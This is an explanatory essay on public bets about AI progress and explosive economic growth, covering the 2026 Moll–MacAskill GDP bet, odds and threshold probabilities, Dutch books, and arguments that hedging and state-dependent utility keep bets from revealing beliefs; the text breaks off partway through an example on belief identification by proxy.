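# Public bets on AI milestones, and whether they show what people believe

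## How a bet on AI progress works and what its odds say

In a bet on AI progress, named people agree that one will pay the other depending on what AI systems can do, or how they have affected the economy, by a given date. Researchers, economists and bloggers who disagree about how fast AI will advance have often made such bets in public, and readers tend to quote the odds as a forecast. But a bet differs from a forecast, as an example shows.

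On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used the social network X to propose a bet about American economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill replied the same day with suggested terms, and by 16 August five people had agreed. Under the written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the "fast-growth side" of MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen wins if US real GDP per capita (the country's output per person, adjusted for inflation) rises at least 15% above its previous peak within one year, by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win.

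That is a very large rise. GDP per capita grew roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, according to the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth in the magazine Asterisk. At that pace, a 15% rise takes about seven years. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect GDP growth under 2% a year for the next decade, according to the newsletter article *AI's phony war?*.

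### The terms

What looks like one bet is really three, and each person pays or collects only within a pair.

| Fast-growth side | Stake | No-fast-growth side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The heart of any bet is its resolution criterion, the written rule that decides who has won. Here the figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that publishes the US national accounts, in its quarterly series A939RX. Write G(Q) for real GDP per capita in quarter Q. The fast-growth side wins if, for some quarter Q up to the last one of 2033,

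G(Q) ≥ 1.15 × (the highest G in any quarter up to Q − 4).

If the economy never shrinks, the highest earlier value is the previous year's, so the rule is the same as year-on-year growth. But suppose a recession cuts output per person from 100 to 85, and it returns to 100 a year later. Year-on-year growth is then 17.6%, but growth over the previous peak is zero, so Moll owes nothing. Moll posted this clause himself on 15 August, and it protects his side from having to pay for a rebound like the one after Covid.

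MacAskill posted a clause that protects the other side by counting only human beings in "per capita", whatever official statistics do in future. If statisticians added AI systems to the population, measured output per head could stagnate even during a boom. Two people arguing about whether AI will "transform the economy" could go on for years without noticing that they needed to settle such details.

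The bet settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, so the fast-growth side could collect in 2030, for example. Moll and Ho must wait for the first estimate of the last quarter of 2033, which the parties expect in early 2034. Because the BEA revises its figures as more data come in, the parties will use its third estimate for a quarter if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%. Revisions made after the bet has settled don't change the outcome. If the BEA discontinues the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter, whom the parties have not yet chosen, will decide.

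All sums are in August 2026 dollars, and the parties will adjust them by the consumer price index when they pay. This accounts for ordinary inflation, but not for the chance that explosive growth would change how much the winnings matter to the winner. Four of the five bettors would receive cash if they won. MacAskill would pay $10,000 of his own money if he lost, but if he won, Moll would send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk. Nobody has deposited any money with a third party. The bettors describe the arrangement as "an honor commitment backed by reputation", and that commitment is probably strong because they made it publicly under their own names.

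The bet may since have grown. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relays a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, puts Moll's exposure at $80,000 against $20,000. It also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's, though the August terms include neither man. If the report is right, the sums have doubled and the odds are unchanged.

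### What odds of 4:1 imply

Odds are the ratio of the two stakes. At 4:1, Moll risks $4 for every $1 that MacAskill risks. To see what this implies, let p be the probability that the growth condition comes true. MacAskill gains $40,000 with probability p and loses $10,000 with probability 1 − p, so on average the bet is worth to him

40,000p − 10,000(1 − p) = 50,000p − 10,000 dollars.

This is zero when p = 10,000 / (10,000 + 40,000) = 20%. This is the threshold probability, at which neither side expects to gain or lose money. In general, it is the stake of the person betting that the event will happen, divided by the sum of both stakes. Odds of 4:1 therefore give a threshold of one in five, though they are easily misread as "one in four". In another public bet, *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, one party pays $5,000 if no crash comes by the end of 2026 and the other pays $25,000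 if one does. The odds are 5:1, so the threshold is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.67%, rather than one in five.

Suppose MacAskill believes the chance of explosive growth is 30% and Moll believes it is 5% (both figures are invented for illustration). If p is the chance of explosive growth, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth 50,000p − 10,000, which is +$5,000 at his 30%. Moll's side is worth 10,000 − 50,000p, which is +$7,500 at his 5%. Both expect to gain only because each uses his own estimate of p. At any single value of p, one man's expected gain is exactly the other's expected loss.

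Under the odds, the bettors wrote "Implied probability of the fast-growth scenario: 20%". This figure is a threshold between their beliefs, not a forecast they share. MacAskill's probability is somewhere above it and Moll's somewhere below, so MacAskill's acceptance fits a belief of 21% as well as one of 90%. If MacAskill believes 30% and Moll 5%, as in the example, and MacAskill still stakes $10,000, odds of 9:1 would put the threshold at 10% and give MacAskill an expected gain of $20,000 and Moll one of $5,000. At 3:1 the threshold would be 25%, and the expected gains would be $2,000 for MacAskill and $8,000 for Moll. Both men should be glad to take either bet. Where the threshold falls between 5% and 30% depends on who proposes what and how hard each side bargains.

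The size of the stakes does not move the threshold either. Ho has $200,000 at risk and Moll $40,000, at identical odds.

Moll's writing is better evidence of his beliefs than his odds are. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and treat 4–5% a year as a much more reasonable baseline. The bet would be worth taking for Moll even if he thought the chance was 19%, but few people would call a 19% chance "extremely unlikely". Oddly, Moll and Imas also write that "we are not making a forecast", then link to the bet in the next sentence as proof that there is money behind the argument.

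### Economic effects and capability milestones

The fast-growth side can win the growth bet even if AI didn't cause the growth, because a 15% rise from any source except a recession rebound would count. The bet is about an economic effect that AI might have. Many other bets are about capability milestones, which are specific things an AI system must do by a set date, such as reaching a certain score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or producing a publishable mathematical proof.

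Someone can be optimistic about AI milestones and still bet against rapid growth. Moll and his co-author, the economist Alex Imas, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they doubt the steps that lead from there to GDP growth. They argue that double-digit growth would require several conditions to hold at once. Automation would have to spread fast through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research itself, and AI-driven cyber incidents would have to stay rare enough not to destroy the gains.

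Scenarios published by the AI company Anthropic illustrate how AI could reach a major capability milestone without the economy growing by 15% in a year. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three of them, none of which is a prediction. In the middle one, AI can perform half of all knowledge work by 2030, and American GDP that year is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. Someone who had bet on that capability would win, but growth would still be far below 15% a year. Annual growth reaches 15% only in the "extreme" scenario, which requires both AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves and rapid adoption by businesses. That figure is for total GDP, and population growth would make the figure per person slightly lower, so even the extreme scenario is only roughly at the threshold that MacAskill's side needs to exceed.

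GDP also has a problem as a measure. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell grants that GDP tracks prosperity closely across countries and over time within one country. But he argues that the link is weak across the different paths technology might take, so weak that the future with slower GDP growth would often be the better one to live in. If he is right, AI could advance enormously and improve many lives, and Moll and Ho could still win.

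The economist Bryan Caplan has bet on both kinds of question against the same opponent, Matthew Barnett. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan wrote that Barnett seemed likely to win an earlier bet on whether an AI system could earn top grades on Caplan's exams, and then offered him a new one on economic growth. Barnett argues that software is easy to copy, so a workforce of AI systems can expand far faster than a human one. Caplan replied that any technology faces hundreds of real-world bottlenecks, especially political ones, and that in some places getting the right building permits takes a decade. Caplan pays if real gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043, and Barnett pays if it does not. The stakes are $2,000 against $500, fixed as quantities of S&P 500 stock at July 2023 prices.

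Barnett already had a similar bet with Ted Sanders, for $4,000 against $1,000. Both bets have 4:1 odds, as does the bet of August 2026, and the threshold is again 20%. But Barnett also beats Sanders if world energy consumption jumps by 30%, while he has only one way to beat Caplan. Neither bet is about the same country, rate or date as Moll's, so a quoted "20%" means little without its criterion.

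### Forecasts without a bet

Here, a forecast means a statement of how likely an outcome is, whether or not money is bet on it. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy's opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, gave a 65% chance to explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling", which acknowledges that his estimate was rough. From these forecasts we can tell what each man believed, which we couldn't do from the odds of a bet between them. At 20%, the top of his range, Clancy would have expected only to break even on a bet at 4:1.

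*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a survey conducted in spring 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute. It covered economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). In each group, about four in five expected that little would have changed by the end of 2030, though they did not have to bet on it.

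One way to judge such forecasts is by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a bet between two people has only one outcome. If growth hits 15% in 2031, Moll will have lost $40,000, but that alone would not make a 5% estimate foolish, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

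Prediction markets and prediction polls fall between a private bet and a statement with nothing staked on it. In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, traders commonly read the price as a probability of about 20%. In a prediction poll, organisers ask many people for probabilities, without any trading, and combine the answers into one figure. Once the outcome is known, they score the answers by a rule that rewards honesty.

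The usual argument for betting is that people risk little by just talking, whereas a bet makes them be specific, makes them lose money on false predictions and shows what they actually believe. A commenter made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, while pressing its author for the lowest plausible chance of GDP growth above 10% in 2029. The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for a shorter version, that a bet is a tax on bullshit. But in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a Marginal Revolution post about the August bet, he wrote that he did not think either side was bluffing. He saw a genuine and important disagreement, in which he would side with Moll.

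Tabarrok may well be right about the five bettors, but it is harder to say whether the bet itself gives anyone reason to think so. That is one of three questions that public bets on AI raise: whether a forecast needs a bet to mean anything, what clarity or discipline a bet adds to a stated probability, and whether taking or refusing a bet shows what a person believes.

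## Why advocates of betting say a forecast needs a stake

Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, but it is not obvious what that number means, because nobody can observe advanced AI arriving many times and count how often explosive growth follows. Advocates of betting can draw on an old answer from philosophy, that a person's probability for an event is the price they would consider fair for a bet that pays $1 if it happens.

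### Belief as a price

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the English philosopher Frank Ramsey explained a degree of belief (how strongly someone believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1) in terms of the odds at which that person would bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti soon reached a similar account independently.

In de Finetti's version, you name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if AI systems become better than any human expert before 2029, and nothing otherwise. Your opponent then chooses whether you must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If you think the ticket is worth $20 but name $40, your opponent can make you buy it, and you expect to lose $20. If you name $5, he can make you sell it, and you expect to lose $15. You expect to lose nothing, whichever he chooses, only if you name $20. So your probability is 20%, and paying $20 for the ticket is the same as betting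 at odds of 4:1.

Ramsey thought that we make bets like this all the time. Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if the chance seemed too low. On this view, a wager is an unusually clear example of acting on a belief because it comes with a number.

Odds make some disagreements about AI precise. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027. They disagree about how likely an "intelligence explosion" is to produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%, and adds that both agree the difference is not huge.

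The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts is large enough to trade on. Erdil should value the $100 ticket at about $20 and Kokotajlo at more than $50, so both would expect to gain if Kokotajlo bought it from Erdil for $35. Even someone who didn't know what it feels like to think something is "20% likely" could understand what each man should be willing to pay.

### A Dutch book

Prices can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, a 45% chance that it will do so from 2029 through 2039, and a 45% chance that it will do so later or never. Each figure sounds reasonable on its own, and a forecaster who gave them in three separate interviews might never notice that they add up to 110%.

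An opponent can now sell the forecaster three tickets, one for each period, at the forecaster's own prices of $20, $45 and $45, for a total of $110. Exactly one ticket will pay $100, so the forecaster loses $10 whatever happens. If the probabilities had been 20%, 35% and 35%, the opponent would have bought the three tickets from the forecaster for $90 and collected $100, again leaving the forecaster with a $10 loss. A set of bets that loses money in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that an opponent can make a Dutch book against anyone whose prices break the rules of probability.

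Together the three tickets pay a guaranteed $100, and the sure loss comes from valuing them at $110. A real forecaster could notice the trick and refuse the third ticket, but that valuation is a mistake even if nobody ever exploits it.

The Dutch book argument is about consistency, not accuracy. A forecaster who gives the three periods 90%, 9% and 1% is safe from a Dutch book, and so is one who gives them 1%, 9% and 90%, though the two forecasts can hardly both be accurate. Finding the mistake also doesn't require a bet, because anyone can add up the probabilities and see whether they total 100%.

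### Beliefs without bets

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected to defining a degree of belief as a readiness to bet. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but doesn't care how anything turns out. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but no bet on it attracts him. By that definition he would have no degrees of belief, yet he clearly has beliefs and holds some more firmly than others.

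A different problem arises when making a bet changes the chance of the outcome, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) discuss in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* explains that how strongly someone believes a claim can differ from how strongly she believes it would come true if she bet on it. Suppose an engineer thinks her team has a 40% chance of reaching a benchmark score by December. If she had money on the result, she would work weekends, and she thinks the chance would then be 60%. She would therefore pay $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if the team succeeds, and anyone who inferred her belief from that price would overestimate it. Ramsey had already noticed that offering someone a bet may alter the opinion the bet is supposed to measure.

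The best reply is that a bet measures belief, much as a thermometer measures heat. The reading is not the heat itself and can be wrong, but it is still a good way to find out how hot something is. The monk can also judge that $90 is a fair price for a $100 ticket on Everest without wanting to buy or sell one. His judgement about which prices are fair connects his belief to betting, even if he has no desire for money.

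This reply seems right, but it weakens the case for actual betting. If a judgement of fairness is enough, then Erdil's 20% has a clear meaning even if he never bets a dollar. The philosophical argument supports asking forecasters for numbers they could in principle bet at. To show that forecasters should actually bet, advocates need a claim about how people behave when they have nothing at stake.

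### The case for real money

In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Hanson worried that academic life rewards scientists for much besides being right. He proposed markets in which anyone could bet on disputed scientific questions. The odds would show everyone the current consensus, and a person who saw that it was wrong could make money by betting against it, which would also move the odds.

Tabarrok's argument came out of a dispute over the 2012 US presidential election. The statistician Nate Silver, who wrote a forecasting blog at the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election and offered one of his critics a bet. The paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, called the offer inappropriate for a Times journalist and said it would help critics who wanted to portray Silver as partisan. Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) that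 a well-designed bet would show Silver was not partisan. Silver's model put the odds on Obama between 3 and 4 to 1, a probability of 75% to 80%. At those odds Silver should have been willing to take either side, so a coin toss could have decided which candidate he backed.

Tabarrok went further and suggested that the Times should bet part of Silver's salary at his model's odds, choose the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. This "blind trust bet" would stop Silver from caring who won. Tabarrok thought it would also make him "very interested in the accuracy of the forecast", but Silver could exaggerate without losing money on average. Suppose the two stakes always total $1,000, and Silver believes Obama has an 80% chance of winning but publishes 90%. If he is assigned Obama, he stakes $900 to win $100 and expects to lose $100. If he is assigned Mitt Romney, he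 stakes $100 to win $900 and expects to gain $100. On average he expects to break even, just as he would if he had published 80%. His results would vary slightly more, which might bother him if he is cautious.

De Finetti's rule fixes this by letting the critic choose the side. A critic who also puts Obama's chance at 80% will make Silver back Obama at the inflated price, and Silver will expect to lose $100. Silver therefore protects himself best by giving his honest number, just as a child cutting a cake does best to cut it evenly when someone else will pick the first slice.

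Tabarrok noted that Sullivan treated betting as unseemly without really arguing against it. Hanson suggests several sources of that feeling in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on Overcoming Bias. A bet looks like impulsive spending unless the bettor has a regular budget for it. People who quote market odds to support a claim bring outsiders into a conversation meant for "one of us". Betting also undermines the pretence that a speaker's wealth doesn't affect how seriously others should take him. These points explain why people dislike bets, but they don't show that the odds would be wrong. The point about wealth is still a fair complaint if people treat the size of a stake as a measure of conviction.

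Caplan thinks people should be willing to bet on what they say in public. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he writes that he once thought bettors were fools, but Hanson changed his mind and he now thinks people who refuse to bet are knaves. Under the "Betting Norm" he describes in Bet On It's *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, people would expect public figures to bet large sums on their literal statements. He also promotes a "Bettors' Oath", a promise to bet on any public statement one makes or retract it. He thinks readers should stop following pundits who won't bet.

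### What a bet is supposed to add

Advocates often treat four benefits of betting as one: a precise claim, a date, a penalty for error and a public record. Some of these depend on money more than others.

Caplan's favourite evidence that betting makes people more precise concerns the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who was famous for predicting ecological disaster and lost a bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon 15 more bets. In Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Caplan observes that these offers were mild-mannered, with none of Ehrlich's usual hyperbole. He expects that politicians would also drop their hyperbole if they had to bet. Supporters of a minimum wage say that every hard-working American deserves a decent wage, never that there is a 70% chance that the wage gains will outweigh the lost jobs. Ehrlich's offers show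 that someone can drop the hyperbole when drafting a bet, but if the terms are milder than the speeches, the outcome of the bets would not show whether the speeches were right.

A written forecast can be just as precise with no money attached, but money brings in an opponent with a reason to read the wording closely. Moll did so when he added the clause about recession rebounds to the August growth bet.

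The conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo shows why dates need the same care. Patel's summary gives the deadline as "before 2029", which was a little over two years away when the episode came out in November 2026. In the transcript, Erdil says the event is "maybe" 10–20% likely "over the next three years", which runs almost to the end of 2029. Patel's summary also describes a different event, AI systems that beat every human expert, while Erdil is talking about a feedback loop in AI research that yields something like ten years of progress in six months. A listener can follow the conversation without noticing these differences. Two people drafting a bet would have to pick one event and one deadline, though careful forecasters could do the same.

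A stake matters mainly because it penalizes error. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Let's become a nation of bettors* bases its case on Caplan's theory of "rational irrationality", in which people indulge beliefs they enjoy, such as those that flatter their political side, as long as being wrong costs them nothing. With a bet, they lose money if they are wrong. Betting can also discipline the bettor's own claims. In Discover's *Nate Silver will tax your crap*, a blogger who bet on the 2012 election and pestered people who doubted the polls to bet against him wrote that he hated bullshit from himself as well as from others.

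Suppose a pundit announces a 90% chance of superhuman AI before 2029 but privately believes the chance is 30%. If he has to pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the forecast comes true, he expects to lose $60, which is Tabarrok's "tax" in dollars. Someone who sincerely believed 90% would expect to break even.

But the tax depends on the ticket's price. At 4:1 the ticket costs $20, and the same pundit, who still privately believes the probability is 30%, expects to make $10. He can keep saying 90% and cite the bet as proof that he is sincere. A bet penalises exaggeration only when its odds are close to the probability the person claims in public, and in most public bets on AI the two sides negotiate the odds.

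The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, worried that an obligation to bet would tax ideas in general. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan first answers that it would tax false ideas, then admits that it would also tax thinking out loud. He settles on a narrower answer, that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down in the face of constructive criticism. That is a reasonable defence if people may withdraw a claim without embarrassment, as the Bettors' Oath allows. It works less well for someone who has a hunch about AI in 2035 but can't yet say what would test it, and who would keep quiet if every remark might bring a demand to bet.

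Cowen also suggested that commentators could reveal their investments, which are their real bets. Caplan replied that a portfolio reflects views on only a narrow range of tightly bundled questions. Someone who owns shares in a chip maker may expect rapid AI progress, or just a fall in interest rates.

### Fourteen wins out of fourteen

Caplan puts most weight on a bettor's public record. In the Bet On It post *What a Bet Shows*, he agrees that a single bet usually shows little, and that someone who loses after offering odds of 1000:1 may only have been foolish about the odds. He argues that a long record shows more, just as a tennis ranking is more informative than one match. When he wrote the post, he had won 14 bets out of 14, and he took this as near-certain evidence of superior knowledge and judgement. Cowen, who had lost a bet on unemployment to him, complained that betting puts winners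 in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of discussion. Caplan answered that nobody has time to listen to every pundit, so people need a way to rank them by accuracy.

How impressive 14 straight wins are depends on how safe each bet was. If each was an even chance, the probability of winning them all is (1/2)^14, or 1 in 16,384, so luck is a very poor explanation. But if each bet was 90% safe, the probability is 0.9^14, or about 23%, and at 95% it is about 49%. Plenty of people with no special insight could win 14 bets that safe. They would also earn little if the odds were fair, since at 90% a bettor stakes $9 to win $1, and one loss cancels nine wins.

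A count of wins means little without the odds, and even the odds are not quite enough. A commenter on Econlib (2013) gave the example of someone who believed in September 2012 that Romney would win. An even-money bet would have been a bad deal for that person, because the prediction market Intrade offered better than even money on Romney. Whoever took the other side would have backed the market's favourite at better odds than Intrade offered. A patient bettor who repeatedly made such bets against enthusiasts who hadn't checked the market could build a fine record just by copying prices.

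A fellow blogger suggested that Caplan wins his bets by taking the side a betting market would take if there were one. Caplan, in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, denies this and says that consensus views on interesting questions tend to be "innumerate and paranoid". He adds that the explanation is circular, because without a market he still has to work out what its price would be. This is a good point, since guessing that price takes judgement. But guessing it well is a different skill from knowing more than the experts do, and his betting record doesn't show which skill he has.

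The tennis comparison also assumes that players can't choose their opponents. When someone asked on Twitter in 2013 why people who favour betting don't bet more, Caplan replied that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth" (exchange reproduced by Econlib, 2013). If so, his record includes only opponents who agreed to bet, who may be more overconfident than those who declined. The Bettors' Oath obliges him to stand behind his public statements, but he can still choose which statements to make.

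Caplan's record has since grown, and according to another Econlib post, he has won almost all of several dozen bets. But multiplying the chances together makes sense only if the bets are independent. If many of them rest on one hunch, such as that dramatic change is rarer than pundits expect, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and his wins may be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent wins. A hunch like that could be right for decades about unemployment and elections and still fail on AI, where Caplan already expected to lose his exam bet with Barnett.

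## Why critics say a bet does not show what the bettor believes

Anyone who infers a belief from a bet assumes that the bettor took it because she expected to make money. The economist and blogger Noah Smith gave a counterexample from his own life in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013).

Smith had bet the economist Brad DeLong, at odds of 50:1, that US inflation would go over 5% by July 2015. Smith would win 50 pizza dinners if it did and lose one if it didn't. The threshold probability is 1/51, or about 2%, so anyone who knew only about this bet would conclude that Smith thought the chance of high inflation was greater than that. But Smith had also bet another commentator, Patrick Chovanec, that inflation would stay under 5%, and had given him odds of 25:1. If inflation stayed low, Smith would lose one dinner to DeLong and win one from Chovanec. If it went over 5%, he would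 win 50 from DeLong and lose 25 to Chovanec. He couldn't lose overall, so the pair of bets made sense for him whether he thought the chance of high inflation was 1% or 60%.

Smith's general point comes from finance, where the risk of an asset, including a bet, depends on what else its owner holds. Even without Chovanec, the bet with DeLong might have protected Smith's savings, because inflation reduces the value of cash in the bank. Smith added that he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president, to have some consolation if she won. Taking a bet because it pays when one's other interests suffer is called hedging.

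Tabarrok replied in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that bets usually do show beliefs, because tricks like Smith's are hard to carry out. Many bets are on questions that nobody else is trading on. Tabarrok once bet Caplan about how an expert would answer a particular question, and he could hardly have found someone to take the opposite bet at better odds. This is a good answer to Smith's pair of bets, but someone can also hedge with a single bet if the outcome already matters to her, for example because it affects her job.

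### Betting on your own unemployment

Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will automate her job by the end of 2029. Someone offers her a 4:1 bet in which she wins $4,000 if it does and loses $1,000 if it doesn't. Her expected loss is 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $4,000 = $500.

She might still be wise to accept. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her if she lost her job, because it would go towards the rent rather than a nicer holiday. The possible win then counts for 0.1 × 3 × 4,000 = 1,200, and the possible loss for only 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though the average customer pays more in premiums than she gets back. Someone who saw the programmer accept the bet would conclude that she put the chance of automation above 20%, when her real estimate is 10%.

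Economists call this state-dependent utility, which means that a dollar is worth more to someone in one outcome than in another. Let p be the probability of the event, G what the bettor wins if it happens, and L what she loses if it doesn't. Let m be the worth of a dollar to her if the event happens, relative to its worth if it doesn't. She accepts a small bet when

p × m × G > (1 − p) × L.

The bet has to be small because a big win would itself change how much she needed another dollar. Solving for p, she accepts when her probability is above L / (L + mG). If m is 1, this is the ordinary threshold probability. At odds of 4:1, other values of m move it a long way:

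| Worth of a dollar if the event happens (m) | Probability above which she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 2.4% |

A value below 1 would fit someone who will be rich if the event happens, such as an employee with a lot of stock in an AI company. She would turn down the bet even if she thought the event was 40% likely.

Hedging can also move market prices. Commenters made this point in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Smith's post, after one person suggested that a market might reveal beliefs even where individual bets don't. If thousands of programmers bought contracts that paid out when AI automated their jobs, they could push the price above most traders' estimate of the probability. The effect would shrink if other people had the opposite risk to hedge. For example, corn growers lose when corn is cheap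 and pig farmers lose when it is expensive, so their hedges tend to cancel out.

### Why more bets don't help

Offering the programmer many bets to find the exact odds at which she stops accepting would still not reveal her belief. De Finetti's ticket finds those odds in one step, by asking her for a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AI automates her job. She will name $25, even though she thinks the chance is only 10%. At that price, she has a 10% chance of gaining $75, a gain that counts triple for her, and a 90% chance of losing $25, so the two sides balance at 22.5.

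A colleague who could easily find other work has an m of 1. If he thinks automation is 25% likely, he will also name $25. The two will accept and refuse the same small bets on automation, whatever the odds, because their choices depend only on m × p / (1 − p), which is one third for both of them. An observer who sees only their choices can work out this product, but can't tell how much of it comes from p and how much from m.

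In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the philosopher Jean Baccelli (2019) proves that people with different beliefs can make all the same bets. If we replace a person's probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and adjust the worth of money in each outcome to compensate, the new beliefs and values predict exactly the same choices as the old ones. No set of bets, however large, can therefore tell them apart.

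Baccelli also found a partial exception for people who don't apply one fixed probability to every bet. A nervous bettor, for example, might judge each bet by the least favourable probability she considers possible. Because her probabilities change from one bet to the next, assuming that money has a different value to her can't always offset assuming different probabilities, and under some further assumptions an observer can work out her beliefs from her choices. But the exception doesn't cover people who, like the programmer, use a single probability throughout, as many philosophers and economists think a rational person should.

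### The surgeon's bets

In the programmer's case, the worth of money differs between outcomes by a simple multiple. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) uses a well-known example from decision theory to describe four ways the outcome can affect what money is worth. A surgeon's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what her husband, as an expert, thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by letting the surgeon bet on the result.

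Suppose first that the patient's death would leave the surgeon so sad that he would enjoy everything half as much, including any money he won. If he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, he will bet as if the chance of failure were one in three.

Suppose a woman is having an operation, and the man who loves her would be so devastated by her death that money would no longer matter to him. He wouldn't pay a cent for a ticket that pays if the operation fails, so he would seem certain that it will succeed. Baccelli gives a similar case of an election expert who expects a candidate she loathes to win. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she doesn't care about any money she would collect if he won, so her bets would badly mislead anyone who used them to predict the election.

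The surgeon might instead become an ascetic who sees money as a burden. He would then prefer a ticket that can never pay to one that pays if his wife dies, so his choice would seem to show that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible.

Finally, her death might make him more cautious about risk. Baccelli supposes that $100 would then be worth only as much to him as $10 would be if she lived, and $9 only as much as $3. Suppose he can bet either on the operation failing, which he thinks has a 50% chance, or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she survives. If a correct bet pays $100, he prefers the 10% event, because that bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it pays $9, he prefers to bet on failure, because the 10% event is then worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and failure 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. He seems to change his mind about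 which event is more likely just because the prize is smaller.

The ascetic's and the cautious man's bets are strange enough that the decision theorist would notice something was wrong. The downhearted and devastated husbands are more worrying because their bets are consistent. Nobody could make a Dutch book against either husband, and the decision theorist would write down the wrong probability with no sign of the error.

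The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice Baccelli examines, thought the solution was to describe the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead" count as different prizes. But his theory then has to include impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Other theorists only try to predict what people will choose, which doesn't require separating p from m. Those predictions are enough for a company that wants to know whether the surgeon will buy insurance, but they don't tell his wife her chances or show someone looking at a bet on AI how likely a knowledgeable person thinks the outcome is.

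Baccelli therefore argues that any full solution needs evidence beyond choices, at least when the bettor can't influence the outcome. He discusses a method from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which the decision theorist also asks the surgeon to compare imaginary situations, such as "$100 and the operation has failed" and "$0 and the operation has succeeded". Each situation specifies the result, so his answer doesn't depend on how likely he thinks that result is. With enough comparisons, the decision theorist can work out what money is worth to him in each case and then calculate his beliefs from his actual bets. But nobody can offer him a choice between his wife living and dying, so the decision theorist has to take his word for these preferences.

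This would work for the programmer too. We could ask how much more she would need money if she lost her job, and correct the odds accordingly. But if we trust her answer, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't just ask her how likely she thinks automation is. Baccelli would reply that the bets still show which beliefs she is ready to act on. That seems right, but advocates of betting hoped that with money at stake, we wouldn't have to take people at their word.

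### A bet on something else

The economist Elias Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, found a way to identify a person's beliefs without asking what money is worth to them. His example is a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and his wife, who would value money much more if he recovered and they could enjoy it together. An earlier version, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), shows how badly her bets could misrepresent her belief. If she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering, but a dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he did, she will bet as if the chance were 90%. A researcher who instead paid her according to the accuracy of her stated probability would also get an answer of 90%.

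Tsakas's solution is to have her bet on a second event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a clinical trial that gives half the patients a new drug and the other half a placebo, at random. His wife doesn't know which he got. The researcher now asks her two questions, and backs each with a bet:

1. If he recovers, how likely is it that he got the drug? She says 80%.
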